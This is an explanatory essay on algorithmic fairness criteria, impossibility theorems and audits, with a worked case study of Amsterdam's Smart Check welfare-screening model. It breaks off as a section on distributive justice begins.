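# Can the Choice Between Fairness Criteria Be Automated?

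## Fairness criteria, audits and three degrees of automation

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when computer systems that make decisions about people treat them fairly. Banks use such systems to approve loans, employers use them to sift job applications, and officials in many American states use them to help set bail. Researchers have proposed many fairness criteria, which are formal conditions that a fair system should meet. The philosopher Brian Hedden went through eleven statistical measures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*. A system can seldom meet all the criteria, so someone has to choose among them. Software already does much of the checking for fairness, and in principle it could make this choice too. Whether it can choose well, and whether people should let it, depends partly on what the criteria are and partly on what "automating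 the choice" means.

### Classifiers and thresholds

Most of the systems in question are classifiers, which use recorded facts about a person to predict an uncertain outcome, such as whether that person will repay a loan. The textbook chapter *Classification* writes the prediction as $\hat{Y}$ and the true outcome as $Y$, where 1 means yes and 0 means no.

The software usually computes a score, and a cut-off called the decision threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from a beginners' course, explains this with a spam filter. The model gives each email a probability of being spam, say 0.75, and the designer picks the probability above which an email goes to the spam folder.

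The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a wrong yes and a wrong no are equally bad, a threshold of one half minimises the expected harm. If a wrong no is worse, the threshold should be lower. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend, cites estimates that missing a future offender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as flagging a harmless person. The best threshold is a risk of about 28% at a ratio of 2.6, and about 6% at a ratio of 15. Setting the threshold therefore requires a judgement about how bad each mistake is, even though most people would call it a technical setting.

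### The four cells of a confusion matrix

A yes-or-no decision can turn out in four ways, and a confusion matrix is the table that counts them. Take an invented firm with 200 job applicants, 100 from Group A and 100 from Group B. "Qualified" means that the person would in fact do the job well. In Group A 50 applicants are qualified, and in Group B 20 are. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. The firm's classifier selects 50 people from Group A and 32 from Group B, with these results:

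| | Group A, selected | Group A, rejected | Group B, selected | Group B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Unqualified | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

Qualified people are true positives if the firm selects them and false negatives if it rejects them. Unqualified people are false positives if the firm selects them and true negatives if it rejects them. The classifier is right about 80 people in each group, so its accuracy is 80% for both, and accuracy alone shows no difference between the groups.

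Three rates matter for what follows. The true positive rate is the share of *qualified* people the firm selects. The false positive rate is the share of *unqualified* people it selects. Precision (many papers say "positive predictive value") is the share of *selected* people who are qualified.

### Four criteria

Let $G$ stand for an applicant's group. Demographic parity, or statistical parity, holds when the firm selects each group at the same rate:

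$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B)$$

The firm selects 50% of Group A and 32% of Group B, so demographic parity fails by 18 percentage points. A fairness metric, such as this 18-point gap, measures how far a system departs from a criterion.

The formula does not take qualifications into account. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to this in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, because a firm could select qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other and still pass if the percentages matched. A classifier that made no mistakes would fail, because it would select 50 people from Group A and 20 from Group B. To select half of each group, the firm would have to take at least 30 unqualified people from Group B.

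The criterion that Hardt and colleagues put forward instead is equalised odds. It compares people whose true condition is the same, and requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=A) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y,\, G=B) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The firm selects 40 of the 50 qualified people in Group A and 16 of the 20 in Group B, which is 80% both times. Among the unqualified it selects 10 of 50 and 16 of 80, which is 20% both times. Equalised odds therefore holds exactly. (There is a weaker version, equal opportunity, which asks only for equal true positive rates.)

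Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks at how it turned out. Among the people whom the firm selects, the qualified share should be the same in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1,\, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid \hat{Y}=1,\, G=B)$$

The firm fails predictive parity badly, because precision is 80% in Group A (40 of 50) and only 50% in Group B (16 of 32). A manager who learned this could reasonably trust a selection from Group A more than one from Group B. Chouldechova distinguishes predictive parity from calibration, a related criterion that applies the same requirement at each value of the score. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity, because the two groups' scores may be distributed differently above the threshold.

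Individual fairness does without groups altogether. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, start from the principle that a system should treat similar people similarly, and turn it into an inequality that has to hold for every pair of people $x$ and $x'$:

$$D(M(x), M(x')) \le d(x, x')$$

The function $d$ gives the distance between two people with respect to the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities with which the system gives $x$ each possible outcome, and $D$ is the distance between two such sets. Suppose two applicants are nearly alike, with $d = 0.1$, and the system selects one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.5. With the simplest choice of $D$, their treatment differs by 0.3, which is more than 0.1, so the system is unfair to one of them. A hard threshold easily violates this criterion, because two applicants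 just above and just below it have almost the same score but opposite outcomes. This is one reason to let the system decide with probabilities.

The confusion matrix cannot show whether the invented firm satisfies individual fairness, because it does not record how similar the applicants are to one another. Someone has to supply the similarity measure $d$. Dwork and colleagues expect that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would typically do so, and they want the measure to be public and open to revision. They also call justifying the measure one of the most challenging parts of their framework.

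The group criteria also require different data. An auditor needs only the decisions to check demographic parity, but checking predictive parity also requires knowing whether the selected people turned out to be qualified. Equalised odds requires knowing which of the rejected people were qualified, and a firm rarely learns this about people it didn't hire.

These distinctions became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating, which violates equalised odds. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its tool satisfied predictive parity. Both sides' figures were correct. Chouldechova and others then proved that no imperfect classifier can satisfy both criteria when base rates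 differ, as they do in the invented firm. Chouldechova bluntly called fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that somebody must choose, and that the choice is a philosophical problem as well as a mathematical one.

### What an audit is

An algorithmic audit assesses a system against stated expectations so that someone can be held accountable for the result, which is roughly the definition that *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of audits of DNA-analysis software, adopts from earlier work. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, Morley and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes audits of a system's rationale, its source code and its effects. Testing the group criteria falls under auditing effects. These criteria use only the decisions, the groups and the true outcomes,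 so an auditor can test them without inspecting the system's internal workings.

Many parties order audits. A company may examine its own product before release. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) describes a five-stage framework for doing so, from scoping to reflection, which relies on auditors being able to talk to the engineers and read the design documents. Outsiders usually lack this access. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa recounts an early case. Rivals of American Airlines noticed that their flights kept disappearing from the search results of SABRE, the airline's booking system for travel agents, and collected the evidence. The US Civil Aeronautics Board opened an investigation in 1983 and eventually banned what it called "display bias". Metaxa would also like ordinary customers to ask for an audit before they sign a contract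 for an AI tool.

New York City requires audits of hiring software, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires them for very large online platforms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the first reports on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram under the European law, all by the accounting firm EY. How much an auditor can see is still negotiated, because companies worry about trade secrets and privacy.

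In standard practice, as Ferrara (2026) describes it in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a practitioner picks a metric, computes it on test data and compares the result with a fixed limit. A common limit is the American "four-fifths rule", under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. The invented firm's ratio is 32 to 50, or 64%, so it fails. If the practitioner had picked equalised odds instead, the same 200 decisions would have passed with a gap of zero.

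Ferrara objects that the single figure this routine produces doesn't show how much of the gap is due to chance, a problem that grows as the groups get smaller. In a subgroup of ten people, one decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. Mökander and colleagues point out a different limit, which is that an audit can provide useful information, but the people in charge must still decide how to act on it.

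An automated audit is one in which software runs the test and reports the result. That still leaves open who picked the criterion.

### Three degrees of automation

Suppose four friends use an app to split a restaurant bill. The app can total each person's order and show how far that total is from a quarter of the bill. This is measurement, the first degree of automation, in which people decide what to compare and the software does the calculations.

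Now suppose the friends agreed on a rule months ago. They split the bill evenly if their orders are within ten euros of one another, and otherwise each pays for their own food. In this case, called selection by rule, the app compares the orders and applies the principle the rule specifies. The friends already weighed equal shares against paying for what one eats when they wrote the rule, so the app doesn't need to.

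The last version is selection by judgement, in which the app weighs the competing values itself instead of following a rule. It decides which idea of a fair split to apply tonight from the information that one friend has just lost her job, another drank most of the wine and a third came only because the others insisted.

All three degrees of automation can be applied to the hiring firm. Measurement gives gaps of 18 points for demographic parity, zero for equalised odds and 30 points for predictive parity. A rule might select equalised odds if there are reliable records of who was qualified, and demographic parity otherwise. With reliable records, the firm would be judged by equalised odds and pass. For selection by judgement, the firm might give a language model a description of the job, the applicants and the firm's past hiring, and ask it which criterion should apply.

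Measurement can be technically demanding. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, rewarding some for a gap between two groups and penalising others for it, so that the gaps varied widely. A second program then estimated each classifier's demographic parity gap from 4 to 100 queries. More queries and a larger estimating program improved the estimates more than access to the classifier's inner workings did. The researchers had chosen demographic parity beforehand, so the software did not have to determine whether it was the right measure.

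Almost nobody disputes that software may do this kind of work. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues (2023) answer no to the title question of their paper, *Can Fairness be Automated?*, but they still recommend tools that build and compare models automatically, partly because such tools make it easier to evaluate a model on several metrics. With a basic tool, the user supplies a dataset and chooses a metric before the tool searches for the model that does best on it. Some scholars doubt that any statistic captures fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ben Green and Lily Hu, who think it is a mistake to treat a conflict between statistics as a conflict within fairness itself. Their doubt is about what a figure like the 18 points means, so it gives no reason to calculate that figure by hand.

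The dispute concerns the other two degrees, which raise different worries. Anyone can read a written rule and object to it before it decides a case, but the people who wrote it may not have foreseen the case at hand. Software that makes its own judgement can respond to unforeseen cases, though nobody has approved its weighing in advance. The two degrees are also harder to tell apart in hiring than with restaurant bills. The rule "use equalised odds where mistakes do serious harm" looks like selection by rule, but if the software has to work out which harms are serious, it is making much of the judgement itself.

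## Why fairness criteria conflict, shown on Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had to choose between fairness criteria when it built Smart Check, a classifier that screened applications for welfare benefits. The city tested the system for bias and disclosed its workings to reporters, but it could not satisfy every criterion, and the published figures show why.

### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass a suspicious one to the investigations department. Investigators may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city adviser's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

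The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first review. It hoped to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer residents facing debt collection. Dutch officials also had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and had falsely accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

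Smart Check computed a risk score from 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postal codes. A flag led to human review rather than a rejection. *Researchworthiness*, the system's public entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, describes three steps: one employee checked whether the flag made sense, another investigated, and a third made the decision.

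The model learned from 3,400 past investigations which features tended to go with the label "investigation-worthy". Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with this. More than half of the training cases carried the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the city's beneficiaries. The city also admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly applied the label to foreigners more often, the model could have learned to do the same. The "true outcome" used to calculate every error rate below was therefore partly an official's opinion.

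### Four measures of the same decisions

European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals. For the first version of the model, Lighthouse Reports published four measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. Being selected is a burden here, unlike in hiring, so a higher figure is worse for the group.

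| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not investigation-worthy (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Demographic parity concerns the top row. Equalised odds concerns both the false positive rate and the true positive rate, but the table leaves out the latter. Predictive parity concerns the bottom row, because the false discovery rate is 100% minus precision. The false positive share is a separate measure that became important because the city chose it.

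The model's results were worse for non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures. They were worse for Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a flag on a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake. People could therefore cite correct figures about the same decisions to argue that the model was biased against either group.

### The arithmetic behind the conflict

The two groups had different base rates, which can be calculated from the table. The false positive share divides the number of false positives by the whole group, while the false positive rate divides it by only those who were not investigation-worthy. Dividing the share by the rate therefore gives the proportion of the group that was not investigation-worthy, which is 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants (17.68 divided by 43.88) and 53.0% for Dutch applicants. That makes the base rates about 59.7% and 47.0%. They measure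 how often officials labelled cases investigation-worthy, not how often applicants committed fraud.

Chouldechova's equation connects base rates to error rates. Its derivation starts with a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$, so $Np$ of them are worth investigating. The model misses a share $\mathrm{FNR}$ of these people (the false negative rate) and flags the remaining $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ (the true positive rate). It therefore makes $Np(1-\mathrm{FNR})$ correct flags.

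Write PPV for precision. For every correct flag there are $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrong ones. At a precision of 75%, for example, there is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. The number of false positives is therefore

$$\mathrm{FP} = Np\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})\,\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}$$

To get the false positive rate, divide by the $N(1-p)$ people who are not investigation-worthy. $N$ cancels, which leaves

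$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

Suppose the city's model had achieved a precision of 64% and a true positive rate of 50% for both groups. The last two factors would then be the same for everyone, and their product would be about 0.28. The first factor, $p/(1-p)$, is 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones, so the false positive rates would have to be about 42% and 25%. This gap follows from the base rates, so better programming could not remove it while precision and the true positive rate stayed at those levels.

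Conversely, the invented hiring firm met equalised odds, so it had to fail predictive parity. When base rates differ between groups, a model that flags at least some people correctly can meet both criteria only if it never flags anyone wrongly.

### From COMPAS to a theorem

Chouldechova worked this out in response to the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS's error rates. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, proposed calibration as the right test and showed that COMPAS passed it. Some critics also objected that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that the error rates remained unequal at the higher cut-off those critics preferred.

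Different base rates explain much of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica reported. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the odds of reoffending, $p/(1-p)$, were about 1.04 and 0.64. Even if precision and the true positive rate had been the same for both groups, the false positive rate would still have been 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The reported gap was somewhat larger.

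Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores, at about the same time. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30% have the property in question, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in each group.
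- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property get the same average score in each group.

They prove that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the property and $y$ the average score of people with it. Then

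$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1-p}{p}\,x = 1-y$$

The balance conditions require $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. With Amsterdam's base rates, $1-y$ would have to equal $0.67x$ for the non-Dutch group and $1.13x$ for the Dutch group. Both can be true only if $x$ is 0 and $y$ is 1, so everyone without the property scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1.

The proof holds however the scores are produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that human decision-makers face the same limit. A city that replaces its software with caseworkers still cannot meet all three conditions if the base rates differ and the caseworkers sometimes make mistakes.

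### What the city chose, and what happened

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share. It reasoned that an investigation without cause harms people and that this burden should fall evenly on the different groups. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly concerned with the efficiency of the predictions. (The ideas of justice behind such choices are the subject of the next section.)

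The city's criterion also conflicts with equalised odds. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would meet the city's criterion. But only 40.3% of non-Dutch applicants were not investigation-worthy, compared with 53.0% of Dutch applicants, so the false positive rates would be 37% and 28%. Among applicants whose applications were in order, non-Dutch people would still be more likely than Dutch people to face a pointless investigation.

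The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women. The city then applied the same test to its caseworkers, which few governments do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers' mistakes disproportionately affected Dutch nationals and women.

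The city tried to correct the model by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. Among the investigation-worthy cases, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, it did the opposite. This weakened the statistical link between being non-Western and being investigation-worthy, and the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups.

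Success on the chosen criterion had side effects. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in the false discovery rate had grown substantially. The first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that gap had also widened. The city had not noticed because it had not tested for bias by parental status. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to women with a migration background, or to a smaller group among them.

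The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in 2023. The Algorithm Register entry states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics, though it doesn't name the criterion behind this claim. In the pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at picking the right ones. Lighthouse Reports thinks a threshold set too low explains the extra flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain. Some of the reversal may be chance, since the wrongly flagged people in any one group were only a fraction of the 1,600.

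The people whom the model would screen had objected long before this. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in the autumn of 2021. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age, and openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It added that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on all of them was disproportionate. No fairness criterion could have answered this objection, because the council wanted the city to use no model at all, however the wrong flags were distributed.

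In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, who was in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would end. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the project's final shelving to autumn 2024. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworker screening was also a decision.

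In the pilot, Smart Check failed the single criterion that the city had chosen, and it was no better than the caseworkers at finding errors. The impossibility results do not explain these failures, because they show only that Smart Check could not have met every criterion at once.

### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem proves that the gaps cannot all be zero, but it does not rule out shrinking several of them at once. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the conflict when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition will "always result in increased bias according to another definition".

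The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. If the city had cancelled a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random, four gaps between them and Dutch applicants would have narrowed or closed, and none would have widened. The share flagged would have fallen from 53.0% to 39.8%, much closer to the Dutch 34.6%. The false positive share would have fallen to 13.3%, against 13.7% for the Dutch, and the false positive rate from 43.9% to 32.9%, against 25.9%. The true positive rate would have fallen from 59.2% to 44.4%, the same as the Dutch rate. The false discovery rate would have stayed at about 33.3%, because random cancelling removes correct and wrong flags in the same proportion.

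No city would want to do this, because it would miss a quarter of the non-Dutch cases it had rightly flagged and would openly treat people differently by nationality. But no gap in the table would get worse. The gap in the false discovery rate grew after Amsterdam's reweighting because of that particular correction, not because the theorem made it inevitable.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners seldom need exact equality and that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They found many combinations of precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in which all three differed by no more than 5 points between two groups. These typically occurred where the groups' base rates differed by up to 10 points, and sometimes where they differed by 20.

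Amsterdam's gap of about 13 points falls within that range. For example, if precision is 70% and the true positive rate is 45% for non-Dutch applicants, and these are 65% and 50% for Dutch applicants, the equation above gives false positive rates of 28.6% and 23.9%, respectively. All three measures differ between the groups by 5 points or less, as do the shares flagged (38% and 36%) and the false positive shares (about 12% and 13%). A model with these figures would have nearly satisfied all the criteria in the dispute.

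Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, which may seem to exclude this. If their three conditions hold to within a relative error $\varepsilon$, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates differ by no more than

$$f(\varepsilon) = \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\max\left(1,\; 3\sqrt{\varepsilon}+\tfrac{3}{4}\right)$$

For an error of 1%, this comes to about 10.5 percentage points, so Amsterdam could not have met all three conditions within that error without nearly perfect prediction. For an error of 5%, it comes to about 32 points, and the theorem no longer rules anything out in Amsterdam's case. The two results are compatible because the conflict is severe when near-exact equality is required but weakens quickly as the tolerance grows.

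Bell and colleagues also used real data on school tests in Ukraine and Portugal, loans in Taiwan, diabetes risk in Bangladesh and an American census survey. For each of 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute, a program searched for a set of people whose selection would nearly satisfy the three criteria without a loss of precision. It found one in all but 3 cases. One of the 3 was a German test in Ukraine, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. The program did find a set for travel time to work in the American data, even though the gap in base rates between racial groups was slightly larger, because those rates were closer to 50%.

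These searches show that suitable selections exist, but not that a city could find them, because the program used everyone's true outcome to choose whom to select. Smart Check had to rely on 15 features and doubtful labels. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding such models remains an open problem. They add that including subgroups, such as women of a particular ethnicity, usually widens the differences in base rates and makes the task harder.

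The tolerance also needs justification. A gap of 5 percentage points in the false positive rate means that, for every 1,000 people in each group with nothing to investigate, the model wrongly flags 50 more in one group than in the other. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much unequal treatment a welfare office may impose. Bell and colleagues want people with a stake in the system to help set the tolerance in advance. Satisfying the criteria approximately can therefore spare a city from choosing one over another, but the city still has to decide how large a violation of each it will accept.

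### Whether the criteria are requirements of fairness

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) argues that most of the criteria are not requirements of fairness, which would leave less to reconcile. In his thought experiment, each person holds a coin marked with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor predicts heads whenever the marked chance is above one half. It does not use the rooms, and it makes the best possible use of the available information. Hedden thinks it is plainly fair to everyone.

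The statistics for the two rooms can still differ, even when the base rates are equal. Suppose Room A has 50 coins with a 90% chance of heads and 50 with a 10% chance, while Room B has 50 coins with a 60% chance and 50 with a 40% chance. Each room produces 50 heads on average. The predictor says "heads" for 50 coins in each room, and on average 45 of those coins land heads in Room A and 30 in Room B. Precision is therefore 90% in Room A and 60% in Room B, and the false positive rates are 10% and 40%. The predictor thus violates predictive parity and equalised odds. If the predictor is nevertheless fair, neither criterion is necessary for fairness. Of the eleven measures Hedden examined, only calibration within groups passes this kind of test.

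If Hedden is right, the impossibility results are much less troubling, because a system can be calibrated whatever the base rates are. The argument seems strong against anyone who holds that unequal error rates are unfair *by definition*. It is less helpful to an official in Amsterdam, because Hedden's coins have known, objective chances, whereas Smart Check learned its chances from caseworkers' opinions. Unequal error rates may be a sign that those opinions were skewed, even if the inequality isn't unfair in itself.

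Calibration alone is also a weak safeguard. Suppose the city had ignored all 15 features and scored every applicant at their group's base rate, 0.597 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.470 for Dutch ones. These scores are perfectly calibrated within groups, but with the threshold at 0.56, the system would flag every non-Dutch applicant and no Dutch applicants. This example doesn't refute Hedden's argument, because Hedden claims only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, not that it is enough. A city that accepts the argument still needs a standard besides calibration to rule out such a system.

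### Keeping every criterion

Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, argue for keeping all the conflicting metrics rather than discarding most of them, for three reasons. First, different groups of people understand fairness differently, so dropping a metric excludes somebody's view. Second, fairness has no single definition, and each metric captures a part of it that the others miss. Third, a model trained on several conflicting goals may be less able to exploit the quirks of any one of them, and so may work better on new data.

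Dai and Xiao's practical proposal builds on a study by Bell and colleagues. (They say it used 18 datasets, but it used five.) Auditors would report a full set of metrics, each with a range of acceptable differences, and would document what each metric measures and whose values it reflects. Dai and Xiao expect the objection that this would confuse regulators, who need a clear standard. They reply that a regulator can specify an acceptable profile across several metrics just as clearly as a limit on one.

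The reply is reasonable, and reporting more metrics would have helped Amsterdam, which might have noticed the growing gap in the false discovery rate. The case for better performance is weaker, because most of the evidence Dai and Xiao cite comes from tasks such as image recognition and from combining accuracy with privacy. Little of it concerns conflicts between fairness criteria. Some views of fairness also have no metric. The Participation Council's members were the kind of people Dai and Xiao want to include, but a report with every metric in the literature would have left out the council's main objection.

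A fuller report would also not have settled which model the city should use. Of the two versions of Smart Check, the reweighted one had a smaller gap in the false positive share on the earlier data, and the original had a smaller gap in the false discovery rate. If both versions fell within the accepted ranges, the city would still need a reason to prefer one. If each fell outside the range for a different metric, the city would have to set aside one of its own limits, build another model, or use none, as the council had asked.

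## What each criterion assumes about justice

Amsterdam's officials gave a moral reason for their criterion, but they also assumed that the labels correctly showed which flags were wrong. Other choices between criteria also combine a view about justice with a view about the data.

### Two views of the data

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, divide a decision into three "spaces". The construct space contains the qualities that a decision-maker wants to know about, such as a college applicant's perseverance. The observed space contains what someone can record, such as the applicant's score on a perseverance questionnaire. The decision space contains the results, such as who gets in. Nobody can observe the qualities in the construct space directly, so the college has to assume something about how they relate to its records.

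Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions, which they call worldviews. According to "what you see is what you get", the records are accurate, so applicants with similar grades and test scores are about equally able to succeed. According to "we're all equal", groups hardly differ in the qualities that matter, so a large gap between their records must be a distortion. Such distortions seem to occur. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, an American admissions test, work differently for African-American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability.

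Each worldview supports different criteria. If the records are accurate, a college that treats people with similar records similarly also treats similar *people* similarly, as individual fairness requires. If the groups are equal but the records are distorted, the same policy carries the distortion into the decisions, and the college needs a group criterion such as demographic parity to prevent this. If the groups do differ but the records exaggerate the difference, individual fairness based on the records favours the higher-scoring group too much, while demographic parity gives that group less than its abilities warrant.

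Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, extend the analysis to equalised odds and predictive parity. They start from one moral requirement, which is that the gap between two groups' selection rates should be no larger than the real gap in the relevant quality. If we're all equal, the real gap is zero, so the selection rates must be equal, and the requirement leads to demographic parity. If the records are accurate, equalised odds is enough. A group's selection rate is $p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$, where $p$ is its base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. When both groups have the same error rates, subtracting one selection rate from the other gives

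$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B) = (p_A - p_B)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})$$

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so the gap in selection rates cannot exceed the gap in base rates. In the hypothetical hiring firm, the base rates differ by 30 points and the last factor is 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6. Multiplying the two gives the 18-point gap found earlier.

Predictive parity offers no such protection. The firm could select 60 people from Group A, 48 of them qualified, and 5 from Group B, 4 of them qualified. Precision would be 80% in both groups, but the selection rates would differ by 55 percentage points. Yeom and Tschantz take this as a reason to prefer equalised odds when a firm cannot satisfy both.

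On this account, two people can agree about what justice requires and still choose different criteria because they disagree about the data. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks this disagreement is the important one and the contrast between individual and group criteria is misleading. Someone who trusts the records can express that trust through either a similarity measure for individuals or a group criterion such as calibration.

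### Why a perfect predictor can fail

Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity because a classifier that made no mistakes could fail it. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) use the same fact to classify metrics, but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They call a metric bias-preserving if a perfect classifier always satisfies it, and bias-transforming otherwise.

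"Perfect" here means only that the classifier reproduces every label in the data. Such a classifier has a true positive rate of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and a precision of 100% in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds and predictive parity whatever the labels are. It satisfies demographic parity only if the groups' base rates are equal. Wachter and colleagues classified 13 metrics from a published list of 20 as bias-preserving, two of them only if perfect prediction is possible without using attributes such as race or sex.

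The distinction matters when the labels reflect an injustice. Suppose a firm labels employees "qualified" if they passed probation, and some failed because their colleagues were hostile to them. A classifier that predicted every label correctly would repeat the effects of that hostility.

Wachter and colleagues also discuss the algorithm that replaced England's A-level exams during the pandemic in 2020. It used each school's past results to predict its pupils' grades, and so capped the grades of strong pupils at schools that had done badly before. Poorer pupils and those from ethnic minorities lost out disproportionately. After a public outcry, officials switched to teachers' predictions, which removed the cap but did not address the unequal schooling behind the past results.

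Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics, largely because they read European law as aiming to reduce inequality, not just to avoid adding to it. Their terms are somewhat loaded, since a "bias-preserving" metric also preserves accurate differences. However, they are open about using "bias" neutrally, to mean any systematic preference for one group in making positive decisions, and they accept that readers who see nothing wrong with existing inequality can reject their argument.

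They are less convincing when they call the choice *among* bias-preserving metrics an engineering decision about how to balance errors. In Amsterdam, that balance determined which residents faced a pointless investigation.

### Five theories of distribution

Assumptions about the data do not determine who should benefit from a decision. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) compares fairness metrics with the main philosophical theories of who should get what. Its running example is an employment agency that has fewer training places than jobseekers and predicts who will still be unemployed in six months.

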